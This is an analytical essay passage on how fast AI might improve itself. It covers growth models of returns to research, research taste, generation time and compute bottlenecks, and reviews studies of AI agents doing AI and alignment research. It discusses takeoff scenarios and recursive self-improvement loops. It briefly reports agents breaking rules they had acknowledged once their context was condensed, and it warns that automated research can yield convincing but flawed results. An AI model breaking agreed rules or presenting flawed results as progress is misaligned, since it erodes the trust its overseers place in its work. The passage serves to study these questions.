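Recent attempts use a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers adapted it to AI. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let $R$ now stand for research effort, not recalcitrance. The growth rate of software is

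$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda} S^{-b},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With $\lambda = 0.5$, four times as many researchers only double the growth rate. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $b = 0.4$, each doubling of $S$ cuts the growth rate by about a quarter if research effort stays the same.

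For $S$ to grow at a steady rate, $R^{\lambda}$ must rise as fast as $S^{b}$, so each doubling of research effort comes with $\lambda/b$ doublings of software efficiency. The ratio $\lambda/b$ is the return to research, $r$.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Whenever software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ is proportional to $S$. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to $S^{\lambda - b}$. The growth rate rises as software improves if $\lambda$ is larger than $b$, which is the same as $r > 1$. If $r < 1$, growth slows even though AI does all the research. Benthall's case of steadily rising recalcitrance corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so $r = 0.5$. Ord uses $r$ for $1 + \lambda - b$ instead, but the threshold for accelerating growth is 1 under both definitions.

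*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites a central estimate of $r = 1.2$, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how much this range matters. It assumes that $\lambda = 0.5$ and that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes four months, an invented figure.

| Return to research ($r$) | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
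|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36 years | 88 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 2.4 months | 31 months |
| 3.6 | 13 days | 17 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) has produced a jump in capability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With $r = 1.2$, the first such jump from software alone would take 31 months, and the next three would take about 18, 10 and 6 months. They expect software to reach physical limits after roughly four jumps. They put the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

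### Diminishing returns

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, objects that good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement in AI should require more research than the one before. The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

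This is strong evidence that returns diminish, but the model already allows for that, since $b$ is above zero. Acceleration requires only that the supply of research grow faster than ideas get harder to find. If chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while research grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. On these figures, $r$ for chips was about 5. Davidson and colleagues also report about five doublings in computing power per dollar for each doubling of hardware research. So the evidence that chip research became much less productive also implies that it could have accelerated if better chips had supplied more researchers in proportion.

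Thorstad can still doubt that a past value of $r$ will hold in the future. A fixed value means returns diminish at the same rate however far the technology has advanced. Technologies run into limits, and software might reach them long before Davidson and colleagues expect.

### Three ways understanding could change growth

The equation has no term for understanding, but one is easy to add. The rest of this part extends the model, and the extension does not come from Ord or from Davidson and colleagues.

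A researcher with functional understanding of how training works can predict which experiments are likely to help, which is part of research taste. Let $T$ be the level of taste, scaled so that doubling $T$ does as much for research as doubling the number of researchers. With fixed chips, research effort is then proportional to $TS$, and the growth rate is proportional to

$$T^{\lambda} S^{\lambda - b}.$$

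Suppose first that a breakthrough multiplies taste by $m$ and taste then stays at the new level. Growth becomes $m^{\lambda}$ times as fast at every level of software. If $m = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, growth is twice as fast, and every time in the table above halves. Ten doublings take 44 years instead of 88 with $r = 0.4$, and about 16 months instead of 31 with $r = 1.2$. The breakthrough doesn't change $r$, so it doesn't affect whether growth accelerates or slows as software improves.

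Taste might instead improve along with software, because better AI systems have better models of AI research. If $T$ is proportional to $S^{k}$, research effort is proportional to $S^{1+k}$, and the growth rate is proportional to $S^{\lambda(1+k) - b}$. Growth now accelerates if

$$r(1 + k) > 1.$$

| Return to research with constant taste ($r$) | $k$ must be above | Each doubling of software must multiply taste by more than |
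|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.08 |

If $r$ is close to 1, a modest but continuing improvement in taste is enough to turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. If $r$ is 0.4, taste has to improve faster than software itself to do the same. A large one-time gain can therefore matter less in the long run than a small gain that repeats with every generation.

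A deeper theory could also reduce $b$. Taste helps a researcher choose among the ideas available, whereas a new principle can lead to ideas that nobody had considered. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and such discoveries lower $b$ from 0.6 to 0.4, $r$ rises from 0.83 to 1.25. But a single new field would give only a temporary boost, since its ideas would become harder to find too. AI systems would have to go on finding new principles to keep $b$ low.

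All of this assumes full automation, which a lack of understanding could also prevent. Suppose people still have to choose the experiments, and research effort is proportional to $S^{a}H^{1-a}$, where $H$ is a fixed amount of human judgment and $a$ is between 0 and 1. The condition for acceleration becomes $ar > 1$. With $r = 1.2$ and $a = 0.75$, $ar$ is 0.9, so growth slows. If the remaining human part matters enough, machines could do nearly all the hours of work without making progress accelerate.

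### Whether estimates of r already include taste

Some of the evidence on $r$ comes from measuring how much more efficient algorithms became as people put more work into improving them. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch's estimates for several areas of AI, which range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research. People did this research, and their taste did not automatically improve as software became more efficient. Their judgment may have improved with experience, in which case ideas became harder to find faster than the estimates suggest. But the estimates leave out the gain from replacing one generation of automated researchers with a more perceptive one, so it makes sense to multiply them by $1 + k$.

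Davidson and Tom Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, however, probably includes some of the benefit of better judgment, because they adjusted it for other kinds of AI progress besides efficiency. Multiplying it by $1 + k$ would count that part twice. In some models, AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. Ord says these models describe a "labour explosion" and give something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

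The numbers are uncertain enough that this adjustment could determine whether they fall above or below 1. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, objects that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The commenter also sees no justification for the value of $\lambda$, which represents diminishing returns to parallel work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence of increasing returns. It argues that the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models, and recommends targeted experiments.

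One response to that proposal is that researchers should study the tasks AI would have to take over and what stops it. The obstacles it lists include poor generalisation, learning too little from each example, and being unable to keep learning on the job. These are close to what people mean when they say machines lack understanding. Measuring them would not give a value of $r$ directly, but it could show whether $k$ is near zero and whether people still have to do part of the work.

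### Research taste as a parameter

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and how long superintelligence will take after that. In the model, research effort equals research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, the rate at which a company can run experiments. Taste improves as AI systems become more capable.

Taste enters this model without the exponent $\lambda$. This is reasonable because $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work, and a researcher who chooses better experiments does not duplicate anyone's. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a fourfold gain in taste would make growth four times as fast, instead of twice as fast if $\lambda$ applied to taste too. The condition for acceleration, $\lambda + k > b$, is also easier to meet. If $b = 0.6$, $k$ has to be above 0.1 instead of 0.2.

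The model also allows for what its developers call a "taste-only singularity", in which experiment throughput stays the same and better taste alone keeps speeding up progress. With throughput and training compute fixed, the growth rate is proportional to $S^{k-b}$, so this happens if $k > b$, meaning that each improvement raises the quality of the next choice by more than it raises the difficulty of the next discovery. A taste-only singularity has a 38% chance under parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers. Many of the simulations that do not meet the condition still reach superintelligence quickly, because growth can be fast without accelerating indefinitely.

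That 38% depends heavily on $k$, which nobody has measured directly. The developers infer it from how quickly AI systems have improved on various other measures. The model also averages taste across a company's researchers, although a few leading people may set the direction for everyone else. If so, an AI system with better taste than those few could matter much more than its effect on the average suggests.

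Taste might also stop helping after a while. Suppose a researcher with taste $T$ considers $T$ random experiments and runs the best one. If the value of experiments is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the chosen experiment is worth $100T/(T+1)$ on average, which is 50 with $T = 1$, 80 with $T = 4$ and 99 with $T = 99$. Taste can therefore at most double the average value of a randomly chosen experiment. But if experiments twice as valuable are only four times as rare, with no upper limit on value, each fourfold increase in taste roughly doubles the value of the best one. As in Luuk's search model, the benefit of choosing well depends on how rare the best options are, but here it also depends on how much better they are than the rest.

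### The time each generation takes

If $r$ is above 1, the equation for $S$ implies that software efficiency becomes infinite at a definite date. With $r = 1.2$ and a first doubling of four months, that date is about six years away. Ord calls this singular growth. People who use such models do not generally expect efficiency to become infinite, but they think the curve might describe a large part of the rise before some limit stops it.

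Ord argues that even the approach to that date is harder to achieve than these equations suggest, because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Let $\tau_n$ be the time for generation $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ its gain in capability. He proves that singular growth occurs only if

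$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \tau_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

Infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, and their combined gains must grow without limit. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

Suppose every generation takes three months. The first doubles capability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8, and so on. Capability rises about a thousandfold in the first year and about 69 billionfold over two years. This is faster than any exponential, but capability is still finite on every date. Now suppose each generation raises capability by only 10%, but the generation time falls from 26 weeks to 13, then 6.5, and so on. Infinitely many generations fit into one year, so growth is singular, meaning that capability rises without limit as the end of the year approaches, even though each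 gain is small.

If the generation time can't fall below a week, the second process settles into steady growth of 10% a week, or about 140-fold a year. Ord considers something like this likely. Growth would first speed up as AI replaced people and the generation time fell towards machine speeds, then continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as capability approached a ceiling.

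Fermi's reactor shows how much the length of a cycle affects the speed of growth. Its output took two minutes to double because the reaction could not grow without a small share of neutrons that emerged after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that output would have doubled every tenth of a second if the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same multiplication factor of 1.0006.

The longest delay in the software loop is training, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes about three months for a leading model. In a 2025 paper that Ord discusses, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered systems that repeatedly shorten the time needed to train their successors, but they did not suggest this could continue forever. Some loops take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites its own tools, but Ord expects the gains from these loops to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the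 same.

His result implies that better taste can raise the gain from each generation but cannot produce singular growth if there is a minimum generation time. The "taste-only singularity" would then be very rapid growth without a vertical asymptote. A thousandfold gain in a year would still be enough to cause most of the same problems.

Even singular growth in software efficiency would not guarantee broad capability. Ord points out that much recent progress has relied on tasks where a program can check the answer. A system with unlimited efficiency might still perform poorly on tasks without such a check. In that case, $S$ could rise to any level without the system gaining the understanding that other work requires.

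### When experiments are scarce

The condition $r > 1$ assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort even when the number of chips stays the same. Critics object that researchers also need chips to run experiments. A million AI researchers with only enough chips for ten experiments would spend most of their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a heated debate over whether this need for chips would stop an intelligence explosion based on software alone.

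Whether growth accelerates depends mainly on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is $L^{a}K^{1-a}$, where $L$ is the work of AI researchers and $K$ is the number of experiments, which stays fixed. As in the earlier case of fixed human judgment, growth accelerates only if $ar > 1$. If $a = 0.5$, Epoch's range of 0.8 to 3.5 for $r$ gives a range of 0.4 to 1.75 for $ar$, and growth accelerates only if $r$ is above 2. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 should not be multiplied by $a$, because it already measures the return to thinking alone.

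The bottleneck could be much tighter than this. If each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, adding researchers eventually contributes nothing, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find, whatever the value of $r$. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* fits two models to data from leading AI companies. In the first, thinking and compute can replace each other, but in the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, each needs the other. So the available data do not settle whether the bottleneck is severe, which depends on how often researchers have to test ideas at full scale.

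Those who expect an explosion can reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a small model needs half as much computing to train, the same chips can train twice as many, and $K$ rises with $S$. This helps less with tests on frontier models if companies use every gain in efficiency to make those models larger. AI companies could also move chips from serving customers to research. That would raise the number of experiments once, and then the same limit would apply at the higher level.

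Better taste can also ease the bottleneck, because researchers learn more from each experiment. If the number of experiments is fixed and extra researchers contribute nothing, taste is the only quantity in the model that can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the condition for acceleration is $k > b$, as in the taste-only case. A severe shortage of compute therefore makes functional understanding more important to takeoff speed. People who think that experiments are the bottleneck and that machines have poor taste have two reasons to expect slow growth, and poor taste makes the bottleneck harder to overcome.

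AI could also help supply more chips. Davidson and colleagues describe two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. They put the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% when AI improves both software and chip designs, and at about 90% when it also produces the chips. Both loops are slower than the software loop, because companies need many months to produce a large stock of chips with a new design and years to build a factory. Relieving the compute bottleneck this way could still lead to an intelligence explosion, but a less sudden one.

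### How far a system can improve its predictions

Benthall argues that a system cannot become much more intelligent by modifying itself alone, because intelligence requires good prediction and prediction requires data. He uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after someone has seen data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. Benthall finds four ways to improve a prediction. A system can calculate the rule more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It can calculate faster, but only as fast as its hardware allows. It can't intelligently choose a better prior without evidence, because the prior is what it believes before seeing any. To get better data, it has to interact with the world, which may be slow. He concludes that an explosion through changes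 to algorithms alone is very unlikely.

Accuracy and speed do have limits, but we can't tell from them how far present systems are from reaching them. An AI system that is a million times less efficient than the best possible one has plenty of room for rapid improvement. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (ten trillion times) before reaching physical limits. That estimate is very rough, but Benthall's conclusion requires the room for improvement to be small, and he doesn't estimate it.

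His point about priors matters more for understanding, because much of research taste consists of having good priors. Suppose a hypothesis is true and each experiment doubles the odds in its favour. A researcher who starts with odds of 1 to 999 needs ten experiments to consider it about as likely as not. Another researcher, who starts with odds of 1 to 7 based on knowledge of similar problems, needs three, so better understanding saves seven weeks if each experiment takes a week.

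Benthall is right that the second researcher can't get this advantage by deciding to be more confident, because confidence without evidence would mislead as often as it helped. But a system can base its prior for a new problem on data from earlier ones, including data it has already used for something else. Better learning methods can also extract more from the same data. For example, a different network design might recover a law of gravity from planetary data where an earlier network learned shortcuts instead. The remaining need for new data slows AI research less than most subjects, because an AI system with enough chips can generate that data by doing its own training runs.

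## What AI systems doing AI research show

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them, which gives us some evidence about their research taste. A researcher has to choose what to try, carry out the work and judge whether the result is good. In the summer of 2026, two groups each gave research problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The model did well on problems that came with a score to raise and badly on those that did not.

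### Research with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Opus 4.8 to do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. They picked ten well-known failures, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel to train the behaviour out of a small language model.

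Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then looked at all the results so far and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks. If a method closes a share $c_i$ of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result on benchmark $i$, its overall score is the geometric mean

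$$(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_m)^{1/m}.$$

A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, so an agent could not do well by improving results on only the easy benchmarks.

The agents' methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to suggest ideas. The researchers supplied 30, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

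That comparison favours the agents because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were all equally good, random variation alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

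Chen and colleagues also tested whether people should choose the agents' starting point. They compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own. The human ideas did not improve the results, which suggests that current agents may not need an experienced researcher to guide this kind of search. But all the agents had read a survey of published research, and people had chosen the goal and the benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the resulting methods did not carry over to other tests. The research therefore succeeded partly because of the judgment people used in designing the scoring before the agents started.

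### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no score attached. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to TabPFN, a model that reads tables.

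For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented processors and web access. Nobody had published the answer, so the agent could not look it up. The researchers who wrote the original paper, after months of work on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix, and nine of the eleven who answered expected that they would.

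| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The reviewers objected that the agents had chosen their data and experiments for no good reason, drawn conclusions that did not follow, and written papers that were very hard to read. In the personas paper, the traits looked hand-picked and one measure may have been circular. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

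The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers noticed that these ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents' problems began when experiments failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

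Kirgis and colleagues had also given the agents AI reviewers. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had rated the early drafts favorably.

A second attempt at the TabPFN question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had much the same faults. Sol did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

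Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own ways of answering the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they released the reviews and most of the logs so that others can check their interpretation. Stronger models have come out since, but METR found in November that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, which suggests that the weakness remains.

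### What the companies measure

AI companies have far more data on how agents do research, but their measures are harder to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

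By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end add as much to the total as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Between January and August, output grew in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which probably understates planning, because a decision to cancel a project can take one sentence while carrying one out can take thousands of lines of code.

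OpenAI's most informative figure is that, over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure includes only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and an AI classifier sorted them. It also doesn't show how much help the agents needed, because a ten-second correction and an hour of redesign both count as an intervention.

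Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads". According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of this work in August with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March. This test is stricter than OpenAI's because people do not manage each step. But they still set the direction, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

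Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to a test of research taste. gentic.news reports that the company compared what models and researchers chose to do next in a research session. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If the comparison was fair, models have gone from about equal to people to clearly better at this kind of decision. But choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing or abandoning a project. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were also good at small corrections, such as rerunning an experiment after criticism, but failed when they needed to start again.

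Automating one part of the work can move the delay to another part, such as checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### How much faster the research goes

None of these measures shows whether AI models are improving faster. The best evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Infobae reports METR's guess, which carries a lot of uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 2 times, so AI made its progress roughly two-thirds faster than it would otherwise have been.

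The gain came mostly from people working with AI assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

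In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the figure is right, a twelvefold gain for individuals could mean a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and does not speed up the other 45%, the whole job takes $0.45 + 0.55/12 \approx 0.50$ of the original time. Nearly all of that remaining time is spent on the work AI did not speed up.

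Estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn. thezvi notes that Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its estimate for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR got 1.9 by including unreleased models, so part of the rise reflects which models the estimates covered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

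Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of capability growth. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) describes two statements the company made about it in November. On the 9th, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was unsure. On the 10th, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. METR had already argued, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's July models may have crossed an early warning threshold.

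Naam reads the evidence very differently, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam as arguing that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of research, that returns to AI research are diminishing, and that progress would need exponentially more computing and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

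METR's report, published after Naam's essay, is good evidence against that last claim, at least for well-defined tasks at one company. His reading of OpenAI's data still seems right about what agents can do without help, but their abilities are improving. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths.

METR's result doesn't settle Naam's main claim, which is about whether the loop can sustain itself. Better tools could double the speed of research once and then raise it no further, as a one-time gain in taste does in the growth model. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

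### The comparison with mathematics

Noahpinion also quotes Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who expects AI to progress at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. According to Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Patel says the model took 88 hours. He thinks AI research also has many easy gains that a persistent enough system could find.

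A company's announcement does not establish that a proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, waits at least two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept a solution, so it could not award this prize before late 2028. Software can check a proof much faster if someone writes every step in a formal language, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

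Even if the proof is correct, it shows only that a model can answer a hard question when people have already posed it and agreed on what would count as an answer. It doesn't show that a model can tell which questions are worth asking. The conditions resemble the ones Chen and colleagues set up, except that a proof is either right or wrong, while a method can score well on a benchmark without really working.

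Persistence doesn't seem to be enough without such a check. In their second attempt at the TabPFN question, Kirgis and colleagues used software that restarted GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it stopped with money left. Sol kept working until the money ran out and still produced a poor paper. An AI reviewer gave an opinion of each draft, but Sol had no reliable way to tell whether a new idea was better than the last.

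Patel could reply that AI companies don't need many new ideas of the kind presented at NeurIPS. A faster training run or a higher benchmark score is easy to recognise, and AlphaEvolve has already found such improvements. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from raising well-chosen scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, poor judgment will slow AI research much less than their results suggest. METR's finding fits that possibility, since Anthropic sped up while its models still needed people to direct them.

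There are two reasons to expect trouble when AI systems move to research tasks without clear scores. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that automated researchers can't evaluate success on tasks they don't yet understand, and that the data they would need to practise most tasks doesn't exist. AI systems might then improve quickly at code and mathematics while their other abilities lag far behind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard to supervise, convincing results can contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. A team that builds on such errors may wrongly believe it is making rapid progress.

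### Why the agents' judgment was poor

Kirgis and colleagues' results clearly show that Opus 4.8 understood a good deal of the research, in the functional sense. Its first hypotheses resembled those of experts, and its reviews of its own papers identified many of the real flaws. But the reviews listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. GPT-4o's failed rhyme was a similar case.

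Poor memory could produce the same behaviour. When an agent's history got too long, the software condensed it, and the agents increasingly broke rules they had acknowledged at the start, including the page limit. A software fault also forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and the personas agent five times, losing some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two papers were about equally bad, but two papers are too few to show that. The large effect of better memory on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is a good reason to take this explanation seriously.

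But memory can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues' agents made steady progress even though they began every attempt in a new session, with only a file of notes on what they had tried. An agent can use scores to choose which past attempts to build on, even if it remembers little about them. Without a score, it has to remember why an idea failed and whether the test was fair.

Training could also be responsible. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text by people, who work far more slowly. An agent that could revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon may stop when a person would. Developers also find it much easier to train models on tasks that a program can check, so models get little practice at deciding when to abandon a project. Kirgis and colleagues could not agree among themselves on whether the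 agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or fixated on their first approach.

These explanations have different consequences for speed. If the problem is memory, engineers might fix it with better software, and agents' research could improve suddenly without any change to the underlying model. If it is a lack of practice, AI reviewers might supply the missing score, and developers could train models to satisfy them, provided the reviewers can recognise good work. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers were right to reject both papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Researchers could test whether AI reviewers can tell strong unpublished papers from weak ones. If they can't, models would have to learn from the results of real projects, which may take months or years to show whether a question was worth asking.

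## How views about understanding shape takeoff forecasts

Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up too early when their experiments failed. Forecasters who accept that finding can draw opposite conclusions from it. Some will say the models need more practice, which they will soon get. Others will say the agents lack something that practice can't supply. In that case, progress might slow, or it might speed up enormously once somebody discovers what is missing. A forecaster can also hold that understanding has no effect on the speed of progress.

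| Position | Expected growth | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Present systems understand enough | Fast and continuing | Scores keep rising, but systems get no better at unfamiliar work |
| They lack something necessary | Slows as the easier tasks run out | Systems of the same kind complete long, unfamiliar projects |
| They lack something whose discovery will set off a takeoff | Sudden, at a date that current trends don't reveal | The missing method arrives, then takes many years to pass human level |
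| Understanding is not needed | Depends on chips, data, money and returns to research | More chips and research stop helping with tasks that call for understanding |

Few people fit one row exactly, and many forecasters never mention understanding. Someone who predicts rapid growth may think that machines understand a great deal or that understanding doesn't matter, and we can't tell which from the forecast date alone.

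### Present systems understand enough

Sarma and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They describe a group of forecasters, the "scaling maximalists", who expect larger versions of current systems to become AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, with some help from AI that assists research.

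The group's main evidence is that prediction error has kept falling at a predictable rate as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. They also think the models have learned something general about intelligence, because the models do well in subjects as different as coding and medicine. The forecast depends on this claim about functional understanding, because falling error alone doesn't show that the next model will cope with unfamiliar work. The network that learned to predict planetary orbits, for example, got very good at prediction without finding the law behind them. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching what happens when training runs cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to rise, but they disagree about whether the models will also improve at new kinds of problem and at long chains of reasoning.

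Sarma and colleagues name Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example of the group. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He explained this by a loop in which AI systems that are good at coding and research help produce the next models. But this view about speed doesn't commit him to any view about understanding.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden jumps

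Fast growth can be smooth or sudden, and Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about which to expect. As Sarma and colleagues summarise Christiano's view, AI systems will speed up AI research slightly at first, then modestly, then dramatically. On this view, people will deploy the systems at each stage, so the world will change visibly before any of them is far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky thinks a single project could rapidly outpace everyone else.

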